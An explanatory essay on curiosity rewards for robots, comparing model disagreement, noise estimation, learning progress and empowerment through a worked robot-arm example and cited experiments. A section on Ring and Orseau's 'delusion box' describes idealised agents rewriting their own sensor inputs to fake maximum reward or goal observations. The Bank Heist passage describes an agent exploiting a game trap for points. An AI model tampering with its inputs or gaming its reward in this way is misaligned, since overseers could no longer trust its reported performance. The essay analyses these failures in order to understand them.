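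We can rerun the four-option example, assuming that disagreement about the forearm and the block shrinks at the same rate as the errors in the table. When disagreement has fallen to 0.01 for every option, the arm has pressed its forearm 21 times, tapped the sensor 25 times and pushed the block 228 times. With prediction error, it stopped pushing the block after 69 pushes. But the sensor's 0.25/n falls more slowly than the block's 0.98ⁿ, so the arm spends a growing share of its time on noise. When disagreement reaches 0.0001, the arm has pushed the block 456 times and tapped the sensor 2,500 times.

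By then the reward is so small that almost any task reward would outweigh it, unless the program rescales it, as random network distillation does. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to train a world model for autonomous driving, and it also rescales its reward, using a running average and standard deviation.

An agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it, because the formula doesn't include the actual next observation. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this to plan towards situations where the models disagree. But a plan can be rewarded for the same ignorance more than once. If the arm considers ten presses of its forearm in a row, each press looks as rewarding as the first, because the models haven't yet learned from any of them. *CIG* (2026) addresses this by making the reward for each step of a plan depend on the steps before it.

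### Tests with noise

Pathak and colleagues first tested their reward on pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, but prediction error remained higher for the random pairs. They then used the maze with a television and remote control that Burda and colleagues had introduced. The disagreement agent did about as well as the prediction-error agent without the television and better with it.

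Mazzaglia and colleagues give more exact figures for a comparable test in *Mountain Car*, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added a number that the agent could observe and an action that replaced it with a new random value, in effect a one-pixel television. This action froze the car in one version and let it keep rolling without engine power in the other. The table shows the percentage of possible position and velocity combinations each agent reached, averaged over eight runs.

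| Reward | No noise | Remote freezes the car | Remote cuts the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Model disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Inverse-dynamics error | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random network distillation | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

With the noise, the disagreement agent's coverage fell by 24% in the first version and 15% in the second. The agent that acted at random had similar losses, 23% and 16%, even though it had no reward to distract it. Much of the disagreement agent's loss may therefore reflect driving time lost to using the remote. The comparison is rough, because the random agent reached so few combinations in the first place.

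Mazzaglia and colleagues' own reward scored best. Their model summarises each transition in a latent variable, a short internal code from which it reconstructs the next observation. It predicts the code before the observation and revises it afterwards, and the reward is the size of the revision. The revision measures information about one outcome rather than about how the world works, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the reward disappears for noise. If the code recorded which way a fair coin landed, every toss would produce a revision of one bit. Training penalises large revisions, which may explain why the reward still worked well in these tests.

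*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to self-stimulation. Its simulated infant had two jointed arms and shared a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver, who would start one of three games if the infant pointed at the right thing. An infant rewarded for prediction error started the ball-rolling game in 64% of episodes, then spent most of the game batting the ball back and forth between its arms. At the end of training, its world model still made large errors when predicting this motion.

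The infant divided its time more evenly when the reward was disagreement among ten models. It started hide-and-seek in 38% of episodes, ball-rolling in 35% and a chasing game in 14%. These proportions shifted during training, as we would expect if each game became less rewarding with practice. On a scale where 100 means equal time in every part of the room, this infant scored 93 and the one rewarded for prediction error scored 45, though there were only three runs per reward. Doyle and colleagues attribute the persistent errors to situations that their type of world model could not represent well, so the results are evidence about situations that are hard to model rather than about pure noise.

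Pathak and colleagues also used a real robot, a Sawyer arm with a camera over a table of objects. After 700 interactions, the disagreement policy touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a prediction-error policy. However, the disagreement and prediction-error policies also differed in how they were trained. The researchers trained the disagreement policy directly on the gradient of its reward and the prediction-error policy by ordinary trial and error, which was far slower in their simulations. The robot also had little opportunity for self-stimulation. Each action specified a point on the table, an angle, and whether to push or grasp, so the robot could not reach for its own forearm. The setup also included no deliberate source of noise.

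### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Instead of training several models, a designer can have a single model estimate how random each outcome is. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave their network two outputs, a prediction ŝ of the next observation s and a variance σ̂² that expresses how far off the prediction is likely to be. The reward, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

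r = (s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the faulty sensor the network should learn to predict 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With η = 1 the reward is then 0, and with η = 2, the value in their video-game experiments, it is −0.25, so the agent would avoid the sensor.

In grid worlds of four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. An ordinary prediction-error agent then visited far fewer places, while the agent that subtracted the noise was almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the agent could replace the picture with random photographs. Subtracting the noise worked better than prediction error, inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation when this distraction was present. Without it, inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation worked better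 than subtracting the noise.

They also found an unintended trap in *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze. Each time the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks move to random positions. An agent with an inverse-dynamics reward learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. It scored more points than an agent that subtracted the noise, because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. Researchers often use game score to measure exploration, so this result is a reason for caution about other results for curiosity in video games, including those for disagreement.

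The method can fail because the network learns its variance estimates from all its errors, whatever their cause. If its early predictions about the block are usually far off, it may treat the errors as noise, and the reward for pushing the block then disappears while there is still plenty to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from learnable error, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones a curious agent seeks out.

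### When models agree too soon or never

Disagreement can vanish before the agent has learned anything. Suppose all the models learn the faulty sensor's firing rate from the same three taps. There is a 1 in 4 chance that all three results are identical, in which case every model predicts that result, however the program resamples the data. The arm then has no reason to tap again and find out that the prediction was wrong. Different starting weights make this less likely in neural networks but don't rule it out. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) notes that networks trained on shared targets become similar internally. The paper's networks predict future rewards rather than sensations, and it bases the exploration reward on a count instead of on their disagreement.

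Models that are too simple can also agree on a wrong answer. Pathak and colleagues mention a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are not random but are extremely hard to predict. A prediction-error agent could play with them forever. A disagreement agent will move on if its models all converge on the same vague prediction, and a robot that fidgets in front of its camera would stop for the same reason. But the agent will also leave the block if the block's behaviour is too complicated for its models. Neural networks sometimes converge on different wrong answers, in which case the disagreement persists and the agent keeps doing the same thing.

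Noise that varies from place to place causes a more systematic problem. After n trials, the disagreement about a noisy reading is roughly its variance divided by n. If one patch of skin has a noise variance of 0.3 and another 0.003, the noisier patch needs a hundred times as many touches before disagreement about it falls to the same level. This may be why researchers could use the spread of an ensemble to detect noisy states, in work that *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) cites, although in theory the spread should measure only reducible uncertainty.

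Information gain accounts for noise better than disagreement does. If the noise is bell-shaped with variance σ² and the models' predictions have variance V, the gain is approximately ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²). With V = 0.01, a touch has a gain of 0.5 bits where σ² is 0.01 but only 0.03 bits where σ² is 0.25, because one noisy reading is weak evidence about which model is right. A disagreement reward is the same in both cases. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates a related point with an ensemble whose members also predict their own noise. When noise varied between states, the total uncertainty of the predictions combined noise with the model's lack of knowledge, whereas expected information gain still identified the regions where the model lacked data.

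Tapping a sensor that drifts may never stop being rewarding. If the loose contact's firing rate changes over the months, the models have to give more weight to recent taps. Suppose each model in effect uses only the last 50. Their disagreement then never falls below 0.25/50 = 0.005, while the reward for pushing the block drops below that after about 262 pushes. Some tapping is useful because the rate does change and the models need updating. But the arm gets the same reward in months when the rate is constant, because the disagreement comes from the models' reliance on recent taps. Noisy skin would keep self-contact rewarding in the same way.

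### The delusion box

The sensors discussed so far may be unreliable, but the agent doesn't tamper with them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what would happen if an agent could rewrite its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs the program on whatever the world sends back. The program initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything the agent chooses.

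Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they seek. The agents are idealisations based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that no computer can run exactly. Such an agent considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives each a prior probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected future utility.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. A probability above 1/(2 − r̄) is sufficient, where r̄ is the average reward it could otherwise expect. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The agent can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still observe the world.

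A goal-seeking agent gets utility the first time its observations match a goal, and gets more the sooner this happens. It will use the box to fake those observations whenever that is quick enough. If faking them takes three steps and reaching the real goal takes ten, a probability of 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, that the faking works is enough.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce a simple sequence that it can predict. It has to block out the real observations, which might contain surprises, and Ring and Orseau describe it as blind.

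Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more environments. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it programmed itself, so it does better to leave the box open. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau argues that an agent can fake a reward but not new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would make up.

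The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has unlimited computing power, one of its hypotheses is the true environment, and it has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. The world cannot read or alter the box's program, and in this part of the analysis nothing can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" rather than full proofs, and their claim about the knowledge-seeker strictly applies to a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

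### Knowledge seeking in a noisy world

The knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) had the noisy-TV problem. Orseau proved that the agent eventually explores optimally, but he says in the interview that it works only in deterministic environments. There, any observation the agent could not predict must rule out some hypothesis, so seeking unpredictable observations is the same as seeking knowledge. When the environment is truly random, an unpredictable observation may teach the agent nothing, and Orseau concedes that the agent might stare at an untuned television forever, which one could fairly call self-delusion.

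If the arm that knows its sensor is faulty seeks entropy, it values observations for being improbable and gets one bit from every tap. If it seeks information, it values the change in its beliefs and gets nothing, because the taps don't change them. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, built their agent on information gain and showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape.

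### The dark room

A familiarity reward, which favours predictable sensations, has the opposite problem. In the four-option example, an arm with this reward could rest and never touch the block.

Some theories of the brain hold that animals act to keep their sensations unsurprising. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Critics object that an animal acting this way would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, an objection that philosophers and neuroscientists call the dark room problem.

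Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects, and that an animal expects to eat, move about and meet others of its kind. Growing hungry in the dark would be very surprising, so it would leave. They add that in later versions of the theory, the animal chooses actions partly for their expected information gain, which makes a room with nothing left to learn unattractive.

The first reply is reasonable for animals, because evolution can supply the expectations, but a robot's designer would have to supply them. An arm that firmly "expects" to see blocks moving will push them, but the designer has then given it a goal in the form of an expectation. The second reply seems more useful to a roboticist, though accepting it means granting much of the critics' point, since the curiosity now comes from information gain and not from avoiding surprise.

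Learning to predict everything is also a different aim from gaining knowledge. Orseau points out that an agent trying to learn to predict everything could jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, and it would then predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to that jump.

### Robots with limited models

Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked assumes that an agent knows what its own actions will produce, but a robot may not. It could wave its fingers in front of its camera in a pattern that is fully determined by its motor commands but too intricate for its world models to predict. The ideal agent would learn nothing from this, while the robot's models might disagree about the picture for a long time. The robot would stop waving only if its models came to agree on a prediction, even a poor one.

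Simple interference, such as covering the camera, should be less of a problem because the reward soon fades, as it does with prediction error. The robot may well try it a few times first, though. The ideal agent could work out in advance that it would learn nothing from a sequence it produced itself, but a robot usually has to find out by trying.

Static is harder to learn than the calculation for ten sensors suggests, because that calculation assumed that each model estimates a fixed firing rate. A neural network also receives the present reading as an input, and when a camera is pointed at static, every input is new. The models have to learn that the current pattern doesn't help predict the next one, and until they do, they may disagree about each new frame.

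A knowledge-seeking robot can still explore its own body while it has skin left to discover. Model disagreement should fall for the patches it has touched often and stay high elsewhere, which would move its hand to new skin.

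## Learning progress: why a mastered sensation stops paying

Model disagreement is only indirect evidence that an agent has something left to learn. A designer can instead reward learning progress, the rate at which the world model's prediction error falls. If the agent already predicts a sensation well, the error can't fall further and the reward is zero. The reward for noise is also zero, because the model never gets better at predicting it. An agent with this reward should touch its own body while it learns from doing so, and then move on.

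The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described one of the first artificial curiosity systems in 1991. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, credit him with the view that a machine should try to reduce its prediction error to learn efficiently. Seeking a reduction in error differs from seeking high error, which leads to noise, or low error, which leads to the dark room.

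Schmidhuber also expressed the idea in terms of data compression, since predictable observations take fewer bits to store. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) summarises this version as a reward proportional to how fast the agent's compressed history gets shorter. Neither static nor familiar presses on the forearm would give much reward, because no model can shorten a record of static and a record of the presses is already about as short as it can be.

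### The four options again

In the four-option example, the progress from one trial is the error before it minus the error after it. After n presses of the forearm, the next press gives 0.8ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ. After n pushes of the block, the next push gives 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ. Resting gives zero, and so does tapping the faulty sensor.

If an arm always chooses the option with the greatest progress, it presses its forearm 11 times in a row. A twelfth press would lower the error by 0.017, while the first push of the block would lower it by 0.02, so the arm turns to the block. From then on it returns to its forearm about once every 11 pushes, and it never taps the sensor.

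This arm presses on itself in all of its first 11 trials, whereas the arm with a prediction-error reward scattered its seven presses among 69 pushes. The early self-contact is not degenerate, because those presses remove 91% of the forearm's error.

Planning ahead doesn't make rubbing more attractive. The total progress on an option can't exceed its starting error, so the forearm and the block can each give a total reward of at most 1, however often the arm presses them. With the prediction-error reward, the limits were 5 for the forearm and 50 for the block, and the sensor had no limit.

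### Comparing like with like

These calculations compare each error with earlier errors on the same option. Without that restriction, an agent can get a reward just by switching activities. In *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer gave a Sony AIBO robot dog a reward whenever its sensations became more predictable from one moment to the next, and no penalty when they became less predictable. An arm with that reward could alternate between tapping the faulty sensor, where its squared error is 0.25, and resting, where it is 0. Each switch to resting would count as an improvement of 0.25, so the arm could keep collecting rewards forever without learning anything.

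Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that the apparent gain from switching to an easier activity can be larger than the gain from getting better at one. They also describe an early system of Schmidhuber's that avoided this problem by comparing errors only within the same state. It worked in a small grid world with four actions, and it sped up learning even when parts of the grid were pure noise. But a robot with continuous sensors almost never gets exactly the same reading twice, so it needs a way to decide which situations are similar enough to compare.

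### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner call their solution Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot starts with no categories of activity and builds them as it goes along:

1. It stores every experience, which consists of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. All these experiences initially belong to one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
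3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's experiences, and its own list of past squared errors.
4. The program averages about 25 recent errors in a region and subtracts the result from the same kind of average taken 15 errors earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
5. The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each one belongs to, and usually takes the action whose region has the greatest progress. Some of the time it acts at random.

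The random actions are necessary because a region's progress estimate changes only when the robot visits that region. Without them, the robot might never detect that a neglected activity has become learnable.

The first experiment used a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and tried to predict its distance from the toy. Depending on the pitch, the toy moved at random, jumped to the robot, or stopped. The distance was unpredictable when the toy moved at random and always about zero when it jumped to the robot. When the toy stopped, the distance depended on the wheel speeds, so it was predictable but harder to learn.

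The robot acted at random for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump to it. Meanwhile, the situations with the random toy and the stopped toy shared a region, and that region's error was rising. Once a few more random actions had added enough examples, the program split the region. The error for the random toy levelled off, the error for the stopped toy began to fall, and the robot shifted its attention to the stopped toy.

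Oudeyer and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times, and on average the robot learned about the stopped toy 2.6 times faster than one that always acted at random. An agent that chose the largest expected error spent its time on situations with nothing to learn. In the run they describe, however, the robot stayed with the easy situation until about step 3,000, and before then a robot acting at random had learned more about the stopped toy. They attribute the delay partly to noise in the simulated sensors. The delay suggests that a robot could also keep touching a familiar part of its body for a long time before its progress estimate fell.

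### The robot dog on a play mat

The best-known test put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with one object to bite and another to bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and it chose settings such as the angle of its head and the strength of the bash. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Each action took about a second, and an experiment lasted nearly a day.

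In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions. It then spent a while just looking around, followed by periods of biting and periods of bashing in all directions. Later it moved its gaze around one of the objects, then repeatedly bit the object it could bite, and finally bashed the one it could bash.

To see how typical this was, they trained a model of the setup on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the algorithm on it 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot went through a period of just looking, then bit and bashed in the wrong places before it did so in the right ones. It had a period of regular, successful biting in every run and of regular, successful bashing in 78%. The order was therefore a tendency, and some runs differed a good deal from it.

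The experiment provides only weak evidence about self-stimulation, because the robot could not feel its own body. The nearest equivalents were looking around and biting or bashing at empty air, which moved parts of its body without affecting an object. Those periods ended, and successful bites and bashes usually replaced the misdirected ones. But with no object in reach, the sensors mostly detected nothing, which is easy to learn to predict. Learning to predict the signals from skin with thousands of touch sensors would take much longer.

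In a later version, the robot could also make sounds, and a second, "adult" robot imitated them if the first one looked at it while making them. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a typical run in which the robot played with one part of its body at a time, then with the toys, and finally exchanged sounds with the adult. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, report similar sequences across runs, but also that individual robots sometimes reversed the stages.

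Oudeyer and Smith also describe a more direct example of a learner moving on from self-stimulation. In experiments with a realistic model of the vocal tract, a simulated learner sought progress in controlling its voice. It first learned to produce sound at all, then varied its sounds, and then produced something close to syllables. This solitary practice was about as self-directed as rubbing a forearm, but the learner switched to imitating a teacher once imitation gave more progress.

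Oudeyer and colleagues speculate that something similar happens in infants, who repeatedly kick and wave their arms in the first two months and later pay more attention to people and objects. On this view, the baby's own movements give rapid progress at first and less once the baby can predict their effects. The researchers stress that the algorithm is not a model of human development, and the robot experiments don't test this explanation.

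### When noise looks like progress

The faulty sensor in the four-option example is unusually harmless because its squared error never changes, so the estimated progress is exactly zero. Most noise would make the squared error vary.

Suppose the sensor's readings instead follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the model predicts their average. The squared error has a standard deviation of √2 σ². If the program averages it over two separate windows of w trials each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2σ²/√w. For σ² = 0.25 and w = 25, this is 0.1. The program would therefore typically measure a progress or loss of about 0.1, although the arm is learning nothing.

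With the same two windows, the block's estimated progress is 0.31 after 50 pushes, which is easy to tell from noise. After 107 pushes, the estimate falls below 0.1, although 12% of the block's error remains. From then on, one comparison often isn't enough to tell whether the arm is learning.

If the program keeps the sign of the estimate, chance gains and losses on the noisy sensor average out to zero, though an agent that acts on its latest estimate may still spend some time on the sensor after a lucky result. Taking the absolute value causes a more serious problem, because every chance gain or loss then gives a positive reward. Tapping the sensor gives an average reward of 0.08 per tap indefinitely, and the arm would choose it over the block after about 118 pushes.

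Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues (2019) use the absolute value in this way in *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces*. Their simulated farming robot moves a camera over plants and measures its progress on each target image as tanh(|PE(t) − PE(t − 1)|), where PE is the prediction error and tanh keeps large values below 1. They treat a big change in either direction as a sign of novelty. This was fairly safe in their simulator, which returned a stored picture for each camera position, so repeated visits added no new sensor noise. On a robot with a noisy camera or patch of skin, the noise could keep changing the prediction error and so keep producing reward.

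Longer windows reduce the noise, but the program needs four times as many trials to halve the standard deviation, and it takes longer to register that an activity has stopped being useful. With two windows of 25 trials, the arm has to press its forearm 50 times before the first full comparison. The forearm's error is down to 0.004 after 25 presses, but the progress estimate is still 0.2 at the fiftieth press because the earlier window includes the errors from when the forearm was new.

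### Rewards for the amount of learning

Another approach rewards the agent for how much its learner changes. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a deliberately simple test. Each of the agent's actions drew a number from a different source, and a separate learner tried to predict that source's average. The test could include sources that were easy to predict, drifted over time or were too noisy to learn. The aim was to keep the learners' average error low.

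Linke and colleagues call a learner "introspective" if it learns faster when progress is possible and slower when it isn't. Rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in a learner's weights, worked well if the learner was introspective. Across their tests, simple rewards with these learners were the most reliable and the easiest to tune.

Whether a reward for change fades with the faulty sensor depends on how the learner updates its estimate. If it always moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reading, an estimate near 0.5 keeps shifting by about 0.05 per tap, and the reward never fades. If it moves the estimate 1/n of the way on the nth tap, the hundredth tap changes it by only about 0.005. But steps that keep shrinking would make the learner too slow to follow a sensor that drifts, so an introspective learner has to work out whether its errors come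 from drift or noise. The test had a single state and no body, so it doesn't show how well a learner could do this for thousands of touch sensors.

### Forgetting and relearning

A robot can also get repeated rewards for learning the same thing if it forgets in between. This is a risk with neural networks because training on new material can overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An arm that spends a long time with the block might lose its ability to predict a press on its own forearm, then return and learn it again.

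Suppose the forearm's error rises from 0 to 0.5 while the arm is away. If the program compares the errors from one press to the next, the first press back gives a reward of −0.5. Later presses give 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, which add up to 0.5, so the whole cycle totals zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about −0.02 because the loss comes before the gains. An agent that plans ahead therefore has no reason to forget on purpose, although relearning is attractive once it has taken the loss.

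This cancellation disappears if the program replaces negative progress with zero. The arm then gets 0.5 per cycle, so two cycles on the forearm give as much reward as mastering the block. The table compares the three ways of treating progress, without discounting. The noise column uses the bell-curve sensor and the two windows of 25 trials.

| Treatment of negative progress | Average reward per tap of the noisy sensor | Total reward per forgetting cycle |
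|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with zero | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Count it as positive | 0.08 | 1 |

In their early work with the AIBO, Kaplan and Oudeyer replaced negative progress with zero. They first tested this reward in a simulation where the robot could turn its head towards a moving light. Its average predictability rose quickly, then stayed near the maximum, with repeated slight dips and recoveries. They plausibly attribute the dips to the robot exploring new movements. But the robot would get the same reward if it were merely losing accuracy and regaining it, so an experimenter would also have to test its model on fresh examples.

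A designer can keep the penalties or reduce the forgetting. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity reduces forgetting by using separate predictors, so practice with the block doesn't retrain the predictor for the forearm. Oudeyer and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring separate predictors to one large one. Schillaci and colleagues instead store a selection of past experiences and mix them into later training. They report that this keeps their networks from quickly losing what they have learned.

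Keeping the penalties can discourage a robot from relearning its body after the body changes. When skin wears or an arm grows, the old model becomes wrong, and the first touch afterwards gives a negative reward. The robot can recover that loss by learning about the changed part, but if it expects the penalty, it might avoid touching that part. Replacing the penalty with zero would encourage relearning, but would also let the robot earn rewards repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same sensation.

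### Learning Progress Monitoring

Separate predictors and error lists are harder to manage when the input is a stream of camera images. Kim, Sano and colleagues designed a progress reward for neural networks in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) and tested it in a simulated room. Their agent stood in the middle and could only turn to look at spheres. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others chased or imitated each other, and one hid when the agent stared at it. The agent favoured spheres whose behaviour was complex but learnable, and it built better world models than agents rewarded by random network distillation or model disagreement. It had no body to touch, so the result is stronger evidence that a progress reward helps an agent avoid noise than that it helps an agent move on from self-contact.

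Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring. They first define the noisy-TV problem formally. The next observation is

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g is a fixed function of the next state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise that no model can learn because it doesn't depend on how the environment works. As ε gets larger, rewards for error or novelty depend more on the noise and less on anything the agent could learn. The noise can be constant or triggered by the agent.

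This definition doesn't cover a robot that waves its fingers in a pattern too intricate for its world model to learn, because the state fully determines what the camera records. A progress reward should still stop in both cases because the model isn't improving.

The method uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the program takes the logarithm of its mean squared error. An error model learns to predict what that logarithm would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. It trains on a short queue of recent errors, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments. The reward is

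r = ê(o, a) − e

where ê(o, a) is the error model's prediction for the observation o and action a, and e is the logarithm of the dynamics model's current error. If the update has made the dynamics model more accurate, the reward is positive on average. For noise, ê should settle at the usual error, and the reward should average zero.

Hou and colleagues predict the average earlier error rather than saving the old dynamics model and comparing its error with the new one's. They argue that this avoids a problem with the direct comparison, which can come out negative even when the agent has gained information. Under their assumptions, including independent bell-curve noise, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This lower bound doesn't establish that more information always gives more reward, although they describe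 the relationship as monotone. They say the analysis is difficult without their assumptions about the noise.

#### Tests in mazes and games

The first test used the pairs of handwritten digits described earlier. The progress reward fell to about zero for both the predictable and the random pairs after roughly 150 training steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same, and gave the two kinds of pair different rewards before then. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that seem far in time from those earlier in the episode, and it kept giving higher rewards for the random pairs.

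The next test was a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. Over ten runs, the progress agent visited an average of 1,434 places when a wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. It had the highest coverage in both conditions. Hou and colleagues write that it also came first without noise, but their plot shows EDT slightly ahead, with 1,276 places to the progress agent's 1,269 or so. The progress agent covered more of the maze with noise than without, which is odd and may reflect variation between runs.

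Another test added an action to *Mountain Car* that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of position and velocity combinations each agent reached, averaged over five runs. EME is a reward based on the distance between successive states.

| Reward | No noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
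| Model disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics error | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Noise reduced the progress agent's exploration the least, but four other agents explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because its score had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over only five runs. The results support using learning progress where noise is likely, but disagreement might be the better choice in an environment with little noise.

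The researchers also tested agents on video games, both in their original form and in a noisy version that showed a random photograph when the agent stood idle. The progress agent did best in four of the six comparisons they report. In *Space Invaders*, the noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while EME, which had scored highest without noise, fell to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the progress agent began to score within 20 million steps. Its intrinsic reward had been fading, then rose sharply when it entered an unfamiliar part of the game. A designer would want the same pattern in a robot that has learned about its forearm and reaches a new patch of skin. In another maze, where lava could kill the agent, the progress reward did no better than inverse-dynamics error.

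#### What the logarithm means for self-contact

None of these tests involved touch or a robot's body, where the logarithm could cause problems. It makes the reward depend on how much the error shrinks in proportion to its current size. In the four-option example, each press removes a fifth of the remaining error, so if the program updates the model after every press, the reward is always −ln 0.8 = 0.22, however small the error has become. Each push of the block gives only 0.02, so an arm with this reward would keep pressing its forearm forever.

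Noise in real sensors eventually stops the proportional improvement. If every reading has a noise variance of 0.001, the arm turns to the block after 41 presses of its forearm, compared with 11 under ordinary progress. With better skin sensors, the arm spends longer perfecting predictions that are already accurate enough for most purposes. A designer could prevent this by adding a small constant to the error before taking the logarithm, so that tiny improvements count for little.

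The reward is also more erratic when it comes from a single sensor. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and independent noise largely averages out across them. For one touch sensor with normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 from tap to tap, whatever the variance of the noise. The random changes in the reward still average zero, but they are about a hundred times as large as the progress from pushing the block. The arm would need to average about 12,000 taps to reduce the uncertainty to the size of that progress, so a robot should combine readings from many touch sensors before calculating the reward.

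## Empowerment: resistant to noise, but content with its own body

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its own later observations, so unlike learning progress, it doesn't have to fade when the agent finishes learning about something.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, to the sensor reading, S, at the end of the sequence:

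E = max I(Aⁿ; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | Aⁿ)]

Here I is the information that the reading carries about the actions, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions over action sequences that the agent could use. H(S) is large if the agent can bring about many different readings. H(S | Aⁿ) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the actions are known, so it is small if each sequence has a reliable result. Subtracting it removes the irreducible noise, as in the formula for information gain. But information gain concerns an unknown fact about the world, which the agent may eventually learn, while empowerment concerns the agent's own choice of actions, which it can make afresh every time.

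Without noise, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct readings the agent can produce.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the action sequences are hypothetical. The agent calculates how it could affect the world and moves to the state from which it could do the most, but it may never carry out any of the sequences.

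### The four options as channels

We can apply the formula to the robot arm by assuming that its hand is at one of the four options and that the program looks one action ahead. With its hand over its forearm, the arm can press eight points that its skin can tell apart, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At the block, it can choose among four end positions, which gives 2 bits. Resting always produces the same reading, which gives 0 bits.

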